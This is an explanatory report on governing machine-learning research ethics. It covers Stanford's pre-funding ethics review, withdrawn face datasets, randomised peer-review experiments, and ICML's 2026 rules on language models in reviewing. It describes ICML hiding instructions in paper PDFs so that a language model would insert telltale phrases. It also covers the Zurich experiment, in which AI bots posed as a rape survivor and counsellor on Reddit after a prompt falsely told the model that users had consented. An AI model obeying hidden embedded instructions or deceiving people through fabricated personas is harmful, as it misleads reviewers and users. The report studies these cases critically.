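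Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, had tentatively proposed something similar for datasets. Researchers would submit a plan before creating a dataset and learn whether a conference was likely to value it and whether it passed a first ethics review. The proposal is modelled on the registered report, a type of article that a journal reviews and provisionally accepts before anyone knows the results. Researchers would get early feedback in return for the delay, which might make them more willing to cooperate than a requirement alone would.

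Both schemes would be hard to apply to exploratory research, where the final project may differ greatly from the plan. Researchers could also do the work first and submit the "plan" afterwards. Funders can prevent this more easily, because many projects cannot start without their money.

### Stanford's review before funding

Since 2020, Stanford University has required researchers who win grants from participating programmes, such as the one run by its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they receive the money. The review covers harm to society at large, which, under US rules, ordinary research ethics boards should not consider.

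Under Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, applicants attach a short statement to their proposal naming its most important risks to society, to groups within it and to other societies, and explain how the project's design will reduce them. The funder first judges the proposals on merit, then sends only those it wants to support to an ethics panel drawn from several disciplines.

Over one or two weeks, the panel comments and the researchers reply. Panel members may point out further risks, recommend people to consult or suggest additional precautions. The researchers add their written answers, including any promises, to the original statement. The panel then sends its recommendation to the funder. If it believes no feasible precaution is enough for the level of risk, it discusses this with the researchers and informs the funder.

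The board handled 41 proposals in its first year. Stanford HAI (2024) reported that by November 2024 it had reviewed more than 160 proposals for AI-related research, involving over 250 researchers and more than $67 million. The requirement is still in force. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each, requires a one-page ethics statement and lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria.

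Like Stanford, the European Union's former research programme reviewed ethics before funding. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the programme checked all proposals it was considering. Applicants completed an ethics checklist, and at least two independent experts examined the proposals that needed a full screening. Serious or complex cases could go to a deeper assessment.

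Misuse comes up far more often in the Stanford reviews than in published papers. Stanford HAI counted bias as a risk in 80% of its projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Authors mentioned malicious users in 14% of the NeurIPS impact statements from 2021 that Liu and colleagues read. The projects differ, but Stanford's procedure probably explains part of the gap. Applicants fill in a template with examples of risks and precautions, and a panel then looks for anything they missed.

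A Stanford team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While reading the examples in the template, the researchers realised that someone could use the same tool to design poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and to monitor how people used it, but the panel thought that a tool so attractive to malicious users needed more than this. The team consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and decided that the existing guidance was inadequate. It returned to the board for help, which led the board to develop a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

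The team clearly took steps that it would not have taken if it had only needed to add a paragraph to a finished paper. But Stanford HAI does not report whether the researchers altered the algorithm or restricted its release, so the case is better evidence of a change in planning than of a change in what others could use.

### Reported influence and changed protocols

In *Ethics and Society Review*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) evaluated the review's first year through surveys and interviews. Of the researchers who took part, 58% (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%) felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all (87% to 100%) were willing to submit future projects to it. These intervals imply about 26 respondents, of whom 15 reported an influence.

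The 58% from Stanford and the 17% from ICLR measure different things, so they do not show that early review works more than three times as well. Nishi and colleagues looked for a visible change in the part of the research that a reviewer had criticised, whereas the Stanford researchers said whether they felt an influence. A researcher who replaced a training dataset and one who added a sentence to the project plan could both truthfully have said yes. The Stanford researchers might also have needed the board's approval again, which may have affected their answers.

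Changed protocols would be stronger evidence because others could check them. Stanford already has most of the records needed: the original proposal, the researchers' statement, the panel's comments and the written promises. Someone could compare these with the data the team used, the tests it ran and the version it released. For the toxicity project, that would mean finding out whether anyone monitored the tool's users.

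Grant recipients in the 2026 round must file a final report within 30 days of the end of the project, covering findings, impact, future plans and publications. The call does not require them to report whether they kept their promises to the ethics panel, though one more question would cover this. The board codes every proposal for its risks and proposed precautions, so it can count the precautions researchers promise to take. The only evaluation cited on its website is still the one from the first year.

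A follow-up study would still need a comparison group, since researchers revise their plans for many reasons between winning a grant and finishing the work. A funder with more good proposals than its panel has time to review could choose at random which teams receive the full exchange with the panel and which only fill in the template. Comparing the finished projects would show what the panel adds to the template, but not the effect of the template itself.

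### Harms that appear after the review

The use of a dataset can change years after an early review, however good that review is. Peng and colleagues describe Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of photographs that researchers released in 2007 to test whether software could tell if two pictures showed the same person. In 2010 the best program was right 84.5% of the time on the easiest version of the task, too inaccurate for most products. By 2021 the best accuracy was 99.9%, and companies were using the dataset to advertise face recognition systems. Commercial systems accounted for three of the 38 results added to the dataset's website before 2014 and 41 of the 49 added after 2016.

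The website did not warn against using the dataset to judge commercial products until 2019. A review panel in 2007 could have asked about consent, but would have needed unusual foresight to predict how companies would use the dataset twelve years later. Peng and colleagues therefore want dataset creators to keep monitoring how people use their datasets and to update the licences, documentation and access rules. They acknowledge that this adds work to a job that already gets little credit.

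### What survives when creators withdraw a dataset

Creators who discover a serious problem with a dataset can withdraw it, much as a journal retracts a paper. Peng and colleagues tracked two datasets that disappeared from their official websites in April 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of face images, and DukeMTMC contained videos recorded on Duke University's campus. Critics had raised concerns about how the creators gathered the data and how other researchers used it.

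The researchers listed known derivatives (altered versions of the data and models trained on it) of these two datasets and of Labeled Faces in the Wild. They then collected the papers that cited any of the datasets or derivatives. Kenny Peng, the lead researcher, read a sample of 946 papers and recorded which ones had used the data. The sample covered about a fifth of the papers citing each withdrawn dataset.

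In papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, the sample contained 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. Multiplying by five gives roughly 270 and 365 uses among all the papers the researchers had collected. These estimates are low because the researchers kept finding derivatives that were missing from their list. But some of the 2020 papers must have been under way before April 2019, and nobody knows how much faster use would have grown if the datasets had stayed online. The withdrawals may have discouraged some researchers from using the data, but they did not end its use.

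One reason was that anyone could still download exact copies of MS-Celeb-1M from Academic Torrents or the Internet Archive after its creators closed their website. Peng and colleagues, however, found no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC.

Altered versions mattered more for DukeMTMC. One, DukeMTMC-ReID, consists of images of individual people cropped from the videos, and researchers use it to test whether software can recognise the same person in different pictures. Its creators could apparently produce it automatically from the original annotations, and it became much more popular than the original dataset. In a blog post on the same research, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. Two derived datasets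 with the original images were still available when the full study was published, as were five based on MS-Celeb-1M.

Trained models are even harder to withdraw. The researchers found 20 GitHub repositories that still offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Anyone who downloads one can use it to recognise faces without the dataset, and deleting the images does not change the model.

Licences offered little protection. Microsoft allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M and prohibited redistributing it or its derivatives, yet 18 repositories offered models trained on it under licences that permitted commercial use. In online discussions, some developers said that people generally assume a dataset's licence does not extend to models trained on it, because it would be very inconvenient if it did. The licence also disappeared from the official website along with the data, so later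 users could not easily check its terms.

A withdrawal can still influence researchers who have a copy of the dataset if they know about the withdrawal and understand the reason for it. Neither group of creators made both clear. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the dataset "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for violating the university ethics board's guidelines, but not through any official channel for the dataset, and its web page stopped loading. A doctoral student who downloaded DukeMTMC-ReID in 2020 could easily have missed both the withdrawal and the apology.

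Deleting every copy of a biased dataset would also prevent researchers from examining it to explain the behaviour of a model trained on it. Peng and colleagues cite the critics Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who argue that researchers need to study datasets that have influenced systems in everyday use. Creators could partly meet this objection by keeping the documentation, the licence and the reasons for the withdrawal public while restricting access to the data.

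The problem has continued since the two cases. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that the field has no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset and that withdrawn datasets still appear in peer-reviewed papers. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) cites six datasets that researchers used after they were formally withdrawn. It also warns of "zombie datasets" that remain inside other datasets. Peng and colleagues' count is still the more precise evidence of scale, but it covers only published research on faces and people up to 2020. It excludes companies, which have less reason to disclose their data.

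### What NeurIPS's list of deprecated datasets adds

NeurIPS's *Deprecated Datasets* list, introduced in 2022, has eight entries. They include MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, 80 Million Tiny Images, versions of the ImageNet 21k image collection from before December 2019, and the full version of LAION-5B, a very large collection of captioned images. The organisers ask people to look for these datasets in submissions and recommend that authors remove or replace them.

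The list gives the public notice that the creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC failed to give. It also turns a difficult ethical judgement into a simple check. Such checks can change the research. In 2021, for example, a NeurIPS team agreed to replace a withdrawn image dataset.

The penalty for using a deprecated dataset is weak. The page, which still addresses participants in the 2022 conference, states that doing so is "not currently a basis for rejection", though it may become one. An author who would have to repeat months of experiments might reasonably add an apology instead.

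Reviewers also have to identify the dataset a paper uses. Peng and colleagues found that none of the 38 datasets they checked had a permanent identifier. Only six of 60 sampled papers told readers where to get the data, for example through a web address. For 42 of 446 citations, Peng and colleagues could not tell which dataset the authors meant. A conference could make the check much easier by requiring an exact name, version and source for every dataset.

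The list covers only datasets that their own creators have deprecated, so it leaves out those whose creators disagree with their critics or have moved on. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that government agencies, industry groups and public-interest organisations also keep lists, with a report giving the reasons for each entry. These bodies could act on abandoned benchmarks, but they would have to be especially open about their decisions because their motives may differ. The proposal also allows partial measures, such as correcting faulty labels or removing copyrighted material while keeping the rest of a benchmark in use.

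Adding derivatives to the NeurIPS list would probably help reviewers more than adding new parent datasets. The list names DukeMTMC but not DukeMTMC-ReID, the version reviewers were much more likely to find in a paper.

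## Randomised experiments: how reliable peer review is

An ethics flag depends on someone noticing the problem. Authors who resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere get new reviewers, and if those reviewers miss the problem, the authors can pass the check without changing their research. Conference organisers have measured how much a decision depends on the choice of reviewers by having two groups review the same papers.

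### Reviewing the same papers twice

In 2021 the NeurIPS program chairs ran the largest such experiment, reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They picked 10% of submissions at random, found twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and split those reviewers at random into two committees that didn't know about each other. Authors learned of the experiment just before they received two sets of reviews, which they had to answer separately. At that point 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review.

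The committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers, or 23%. Both committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Two committees that accepted the same share of papers by lottery would have disagreed on only 35%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time (50.6%). When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time.

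NeurIPS had run a similar experiment in 2014, when it received less than a fifth as many submissions. The two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%), and one rejected 49.5% of the papers that the other accepted. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore found no sign that growth had made decisions more arbitrary. But with only 166 papers, the 95% confidence interval for the 2014 disagreement rate is about 19% to 33%, so the experiments could have missed a change of several percentage points.

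Much of the disagreement was about borderline papers. The disagreement rate falls to 16% if a split counts as agreement when the accepting committee had marked the paper as a possible rejection, or the rejecting committee had marked it as a possible acceptance. When the chairs showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, 48% of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way, and only 7% were that the other committee had been right. But some cases were not borderline. One committee sometimes found a faulty proof or a flawed method that the other had missed, and on 24 papers both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Some authors also replied only to the committee that had given them better scores, which may have skewed the results.

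The two committees agreed much less on ethics, and flagged only three of the same papers. A method that ecologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate of how many papers with a problem both committees missed. The second committee caught 13% of the papers that the first had flagged. If it caught the same share of all papers with a problem, its 22 flags imply about 169 such papers (22 ÷ 0.13). The committees flagged 42 between them, so both would have missed about 127. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on an overlap of three papers. It would be too high if some flags were mistaken, and too low if some papers had problems that nobody was likely to notice.

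### How often a panel misses a concern

If each reviewer has a 25% chance of raising a particular concern, such as the imagined team's failure to ask forum users for consent, the chance that all four reviewers on a panel miss it is 0.75^4, or about 32%.

The table shows how this changes with panel size. In the last column, the authors have disclosed that an earlier conference flagged the paper, so the new conference adds an ethics reviewer who has an 80% chance of confirming the concern. Both probabilities are invented.

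| Reviewers on the panel | Chance of missing the concern | Chance with a disclosed earlier flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 15% |
| 3 | 42% | 8% |
| 4 | 32% | 6% |
| 6 | 18% | 4% |
| 8 | 10% | 2% |

Doubling the panel from four to eight reviewers reduces the chance that it misses the concern to 10%. Disclosing the flag reduces it to 6% and needs only one extra reviewer. The difference grows if the authors keep resubmitting. Over two further conferences with panels of four, they have a 53% chance of getting at least one panel that misses the concern, compared with 12% if they disclose the flag each time. But if only half of authors disclosed their flags, the average chance of a miss at the next conference would be 19%.

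When a paper is resubmitted, its new reviewers rarely learn that an earlier reviewer flagged an ethical concern. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for previous reviews of a resubmission, because they might learn who wrote it. Ethical concerns often come from a single reviewer, so a concern may be lost if that reviewer is replaced.

A real reviewer's chance of flagging a problem may be well below 25%. If a committee of four has a 13% chance of flagging a paper that another committee flagged, as in 2021, each reviewer's chance is about 3.5%. At that rate, a conference would need 20 reviewers per paper to have an even chance of catching the problem.

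These calculations assume that reviewers notice problems independently. Suppose instead that half of all concerns are ones that no reviewer would notice, and that each reviewer has a 0.5 chance of noticing any of the others. The average chance of noticing a concern is still 0.25, but a panel of four now misses 53% of concerns, and adding similar reviewers could never bring this below 50%. A panel with one specialist who always spots the problem and three people who never do has the same average but misses nothing. Choosing reviewers with different expertise can therefore help more than adding reviewers of the same kind.

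### More submissions and less experienced reviewers

Submissions to NeurIPS have more than doubled since the 2021 experiment. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) gives 9,467 submissions for 2020 and 21,575 for the main track in 2025. Submissions to ICML grew even faster, from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

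NeurIPS recruited enough people to keep up with submissions. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of area chairs rose from 708 to 1,663, which was one for every 13 submissions in both years, and the number of reviewers rose from just over 8,000 to 20,518. But the 2025 organisers had to take more area chairs from people who nominated themselves, so more were doing the job for the first time. The organisers also struggled to find experts on new topics. To disrupt groups who colluded to review one another's papers, they relied less on reviewers' preferences when assigning papers, which probably made some matches worse.

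The chairs also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an exchange with the authors, then staying silent or criticising the paper in private discussion with the area chair. This weakens reviewers' influence, because authors who can get a higher score by persisting have less reason to improve their paper.

The chairs believe that growth has made reviewing noisier. The 2021 result doesn't contradict them, because they are describing a much larger conference, but their belief is based on impression rather than measurement.

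Specialist ethics reviewers are even scarcer. NeurIPS had 105 of them in 2021, or one for every 87 submissions. ICML had 56 in 2026, or one for every 440. The figures don't show a trend because they come from different conferences, but ICML's specialists could not have examined more than a small fraction of its papers.

### The ICML 2026 experiment on language models

Many reviewers now use language models to cope with the work. ICML banned this in 2025, then in 2026 introduced two rules and tested them against each other. The conservative rule prohibited any use of language models. The permissive rule allowed reviewers to use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

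Authors could insist on the conservative rule, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. Kim and colleagues randomly moved 10% of the remaining papers (1,686) to the conservative rule and compared them with the 15,191 that stayed under the permissive one. They also randomly assigned reviewers who were willing to follow either rule, 1,008 to the conservative rule and 912 to the permissive one. For 940 papers, they could compare reviews of the same paper from both groups.

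The choice of rule had almost no effect on decisions. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the conservative rule and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer. Area chairs rated these slightly higher, but the gap halved after the researchers adjusted for length and disappeared when they compared reviews of the same paper. An earlier NeurIPS experiment had found that people rate a review more highly when it contains useless padding, so these ratings are weak evidence of review quality.

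Many reviewers broke the rules on using language models. The researchers ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. It classified 48% of reviews by people randomly assigned to the conservative rule as human-written, against 35% under the permissive rule. Such programs often misclassify polished human writing as AI text, so the true share of violations is unknown. In an anonymous survey after the review process, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative rule admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted at least one prohibited use. Only about 7% of reviewers answered, and the researchers had excluded people already caught breaking the rules.

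The gap between 35% and 48% is still some of the best evidence that a conference rule can change conduct, because these reviewers were randomly assigned the rule they had to follow. But this evidence is about reviewing, which the conference oversees as it happens. Authors make their choices about data and release before or after review.

The poor compliance also limits what the experiment can show about how using a language model affects scores. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores extends about 0.07 points either way. If the rule changed the behaviour of only 13% of reviewers, as Pangram suggests, that interval is consistent with language models shifting those reviewers' scores by up to about half a point (0.07 ÷ 0.13). If the survey is closer to the truth, with 22.5% using a model under one rule and 91.5% under the other, the limit is about a tenth of a point. But most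 of the survey respondents had chosen their rule, so that comparison isn't random.

The outcomes did not include ethics flags or the similarity of the reviews, though both matter for governance. If four reviewers consult the same language model, they may all overlook the same problem, and the panel could then be little better than a single reviewer.

The survey helps to explain the violations. Reviewers who admitted questionable use often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what the rules allowed. Among reviewers who had not used a language model, 62% said one reason was to comply with the rules. Many respondents doubted that a conference could enforce any rule. Some of them wanted a complete ban, arguing that small permissions tend to expand, while others wanted broad permission, arguing that a ban punishes only honest reviewers.

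### Hidden instructions to catch reviewers

ICML enforced its conservative rule by hiding an instruction in each paper's PDF, where a language model would read it but a person would not see it (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The instruction told the model to include in its review two phrases that the organisers had drawn at random for that paper from a list of 170,000. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. If both phrases appeared in a review, a person checked that the reviewer had not been commenting on the hidden text.

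The organisers caught 506 reviewers breaking the rule and deleted the 795 reviews they had written. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, whose authors had put forward one of these reviewers as a condition of submission. They calculated a probability of 0.0001 that the method had wrongly flagged even one review.

The trap is therefore very unlikely to flag an innocent reviewer, but it misses most violations. It flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the conservative rule, far below the estimates from the survey and Pangram. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may catch only the most careless cases, where someone uploads the PDF and pastes the answer into the review form. It still caught hundreds of people, even though the method was public for almost the entire review period.

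NeurIPS used hidden instructions later in 2026, and some of its reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who argued that a trap presuming bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Auer had converted a paper to a Word document, found the instruction and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted it. His suspicion was reasonable, since NeurIPS forbids authors from planting such instructions. The organisers said they had been telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the paper. They could not tell reviewers who noticed it but didn't ask about it.

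Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, thought reviewers were getting too much of the blame for peer review's problems. A blog post, *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, goes further and calls the exercise absurd, arguing that the process was already meaningless and that reviewers will check for hidden text next time.

Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, defends the method as feasible and told The Transmitter that he had rarely seen such strong support for a measure. Authors who had waited months for a review were tired of receiving pasted text. The ICML reviewers had also agreed to the rule, and the organisers had not assigned it to anyone who preferred the permissive rule. The reviewers' agreement answers the complaint about trust better than it answers Auer's practical point, because a reviewer who follows the rules can still mistake the organisers' trap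 for an author's fraud. The penalty also affected co-authors who may have known nothing about the violation.

ICML rejected 497 papers in one year for a breach of reviewing rules, while NeurIPS rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds in 2021. Organisers can punish a breach on this scale if the rule is simple and a computer can find the evidence. A computer could also search for the name of a withdrawn dataset, but judging whether a model is too dangerous to release would be far harder to automate.

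### The missing trial

No randomised trial of impact statements, checklists or ethics review appears to have measured what researchers do afterwards. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) came fairly close. At NeurIPS 2024, the researchers offered authors a tool based on GPT-4 that compared their checklist answers with the paper and suggested improvements. Authors volunteered to use the tool, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers do not claim that it caused any changes.

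Among the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using the tool, 70% planned to revise their paper or checklist. The revisions they described were mostly to the text, such as fuller justifications for checklist answers or more detail about experiments. In 40 cases authors submitted the same paper to the tool twice, and more than half of the justifications they changed became at least twice as long. The tool was least consistent on the question about the Code of Ethics, where its scores varied about as much between repeated runs on one paper as between different papers. Authors could also get better scores by inventing justifications. Newer models would probably be more consistent, but the study would still lack a comparison group. The organisers could have created one by giving a random half of the 539 people who registered access to the tool, then comparing the papers that both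 halves submitted.

Other evaluations have similar gaps. *ESR* (2021), which covers the first year of Stanford's pre-funding review, reports that researchers from 23 of 35 projects answered the survey. Nobody had recorded their attitudes or practices beforehand, so the evaluators could not tell how much the review had changed them. In 2026 NeurIPS designed a randomised experiment in which reviewers worked without a language model, with one, or with one plus structured guidance. It measures the reviews and how reviewers use the tool, but not authors' later conduct.

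These experiments show that conferences can randomise, obtain ethics board approval and keep the necessary records. A trial of ethics review could start with the papers that technical reviewers flag. The organisers would review all of the most serious cases as usual and randomly assign the other papers to technical review alone or to technical review plus ethics review. All papers by the same group of authors would get the same assignment, since advice on one paper could influence the others.

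Before papers were randomly assigned to receive an ethics review or not, someone would write down the concern about each paper and what changes would fix it. About 18 months later, coders who did not know which papers had received an ethics review would look for those changes in the data, consent procedures and experiments. They would record changes of wording separately, and note whether the code and weights were public, restricted or withheld. They would also count abandoned projects, which a search for published papers would miss.

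If 10% of authors change their research without an ethics review and 17% change it with one, the trial would need about 370 papers in each group, or 740 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. ICLR alone had enough in 2026, with 1,100 flagged submissions. But if the coders could trace only 24% of the papers, as in the ICLR follow-up study, the organisers would need to start with about 3,100. Authors would therefore have to agree at submission to report what became of the project.

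Some papers already miss out on ethics advice by chance, since the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 flagged mostly different papers. This weakens the objection to deliberately withholding advice from flagged papers. Organisers who were still uncomfortable doing so could use the existing randomness instead. Some reviewers flag papers much more readily than others, so the organisers could compare what happened to similar papers that went to stricter and more lenient reviewers. They would have to compare papers within narrow subjects, because conferences match reviewers to papers by expertise, and reviewers in a field with more ethical problems should flag more often.

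## Case reports: what university ethics boards can and cannot stop

Unlike a conference, a university's research ethics board can review a project before it starts and, in the United States, can forbid it. But much AI research falls outside the board's remit.

### The remit under US rules

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on research with people, applies to studies that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or regulates (Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). Many universities choose to review their other studies in the same way, but a company that pays for its own AI research usually doesn't have to.

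These rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Most academic AI work clearly counts, but authorised intelligence operations and journalism or oral history about particular people do not.

A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with them, changing their surroundings for the sake of the research, or using private information that identifies them. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording it, or that it would not become public, as with a medical record. The requirement that the information be about the person excludes a lot. Someone paid to label photographs deals with the researchers every day, but may not be a subject if the researchers collect facts only about the photographs.

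Some research on people is exempt from full review, including most anonymous surveys and studies that reuse identifiable information that is publicly available. "Benign behavioral interventions", such as playing an online game, are also exempt if the participants are adults who agree beforehand and the intervention is brief, harmless and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect. If the researchers mislead participants about the purpose of the study, the exemption applies only if the participants agreed in advance to be misled.

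Boards have strong powers over the remaining studies. A board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and it can send someone to watch the research. Researchers need its permission before changing an approved study, except to remove an immediate danger to participants. Each board has at least five members, including one from outside the university and one whose main concerns are not scientific.

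When deciding whether to approve a study, the board weighs the risks to participants against any benefits to them and the importance of the expected knowledge. However, under section 46.111(a)(2) of the federal regulations, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A board can therefore approve a risky study because the finding would be important, but should not refuse one that is safe for participants on the grounds that its finding would be dangerous. Some universities apply the restriction to good effects as well. For example, the University of Nevada, Reno's manual *370. Assessing Reasonableness of Risks in Relation to Benefits* tells the board not to count long-range effects as benefits.

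According to HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, the regulations hardly address harm to bystanders during research, apart from a duty to report unexpected risks to "subjects or others" and some provisions on fetuses and newborns. Boards commonly consider such harm anyway, so in practice they review slightly more than the regulations require.

### Three AI projects under these rules

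| Project | Human subjects? | Likely review | Harm outside the remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model on public text | Usually none | None, or exempt | Fraud or surveillance using the model |
| Testing persuasive messages on people | Yes | Board review, unless exempt | Propaganda based on the findings |
| Training a model that designs molecules | None | None | Someone making a poison |

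A team training a model on public text does not interact with the people who wrote it, and public posts, unlike private messages, are generally not private information. It is less clear whether the rules apply when the team uses public posts to infer something the writers never revealed, such as ethnicity. The rules cover researchers who "generate" identifiable private information, but a board would have to decide whether a guess about someone behind a pseudonym qualifies.

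Persuasion studies have human subjects, but even these can be exempt. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which AI systems argued people into conspiracy beliefs, all deemed exempt by the ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Participants consented, knew they were talking to an AI, and had been told that the information might be inaccurate. Everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy received a structured correction before leaving. These precautions protect the participants, but they don't stop a propagandist from learning from the published results.

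The molecule project shows the limit most clearly, because a board could have nothing to review even if the model's most obvious misuse were helping to make a chemical weapon. If the researchers asked 20 chemists to try the program, a board might examine the consent form and how the team stored the chemists' answers, but the instruction on long-range effects would still require it to ignore that misuse.

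### Switzerland and Britain

In Switzerland, cantonal committees review mainly medical and health research, while universities run their own boards for much of the rest. The University of Lucerne's *Ethics Board* lists surveys, behavioural experiments and research in social networks among the work its board may approve before a study begins. For some projects, researchers can choose whether to request a review. The University of Zurich's *Research on Humans* directs researchers to their faculty's ethics committee and offers an online tool for checking what a project requires. Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences issues its assessments as recommendations, whereas in the United States the same advice could have been a condition of approval.

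British researchers sometimes get approval from more than one body. The research for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had approval from a departmental committee at the Oxford Internet Institute and from the Research Assurance Board of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants gave informed consent, but the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A second board that knows AI well may notice risks that a general committee would miss, although in this case that board covered only research in which the AI Security Institute took part.

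### The University of Zurich experiment, 2024–25

In April 2024 a researcher at the University of Zurich presented four planned studies to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. Only one involved AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. That study was set on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies they find convincing.

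The committee found the study "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson later said the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so the team could not follow the last recommendation while running the experiment in secret. The spokesperson added that the committee's recommendations were "not legally binding" and that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project.

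The university also says that the lead researcher started the study only after leaving in September 2024, and that nobody working on it at that point was a researcher or student at Zurich. The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, nevertheless says that the university's ethics committee had approved the study.

The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply:

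- a generic reply, for which the language model saw only the post
- a personalised reply, for which it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another model from up to 100 earlier posts and comments
- a reply in the style of the forum, from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas

The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post. The instructions for guessing users' characteristics, which 404 Media printed, falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

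Counts of the comments differ. The draft, written before the experiment ended, mentions 1,061 posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments, while the archive later made public has 1,532. In some comments, the AI claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The researchers reported that personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those in the forum's style 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. They had dropped more than half of the posts because users later deleted them, which may have skewed these figures. Guessing people's personal characteristics, the most intrusive part of the design, made no clear difference, though the researchers couldn't have known this in advance. If the three groups were of similar size, the 95% confidence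 interval for the gain from personalised over generic replies runs from about −7 to +10 percentage points.

### The complaint and the university's response

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and, on 26 April, told the forum's members. Their post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), asked the university to apologise, advise against publication, investigate how the committee had handled the study, and require researchers to get moderators' permission before interacting with users. The moderators also alleged that the committee had authorised "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it. If so, the committee had never assessed the version that caused the most offence. Under the US rules, a team would have needed approval before making such a change.

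The committee's chair replied that the university had investigated and the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The committee could not prohibit publication. The university also considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the paper would be disproportionate to the importance of its findings. A few days later, after Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands", the researchers decided not to publish. The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would consult online communities before experiments on them.

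The warning is hard to reconcile with the university's statement that the project was no longer its own when the work began. The two may be consistent if the warning concerned what the researcher did as an employee, such as how the study was presented to the committee. Either way, a board that depends on an employer's authority has little power over someone who has left, so making its approval binding would not by itself have solved the problem.

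### The researchers' defence and the moderators' case

The researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, because people would have behaved differently had they known. They pointed out that forum members ask to have their views challenged, and said a team member had checked every comment for harm. In a reply quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they said the study was low-risk and its potential benefits substantially outweighed its risks. They thought it could help platforms defend against malicious use of the same methods.

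They had a point about realism, because earlier studies mostly used paid participants who knew researchers were watching, and such participants may argue differently from people on a forum they care about. The 2026 experiments approved at Oxford had the same limitation, but they showed that researchers can compare AI and human persuaders without keeping the study itself secret.

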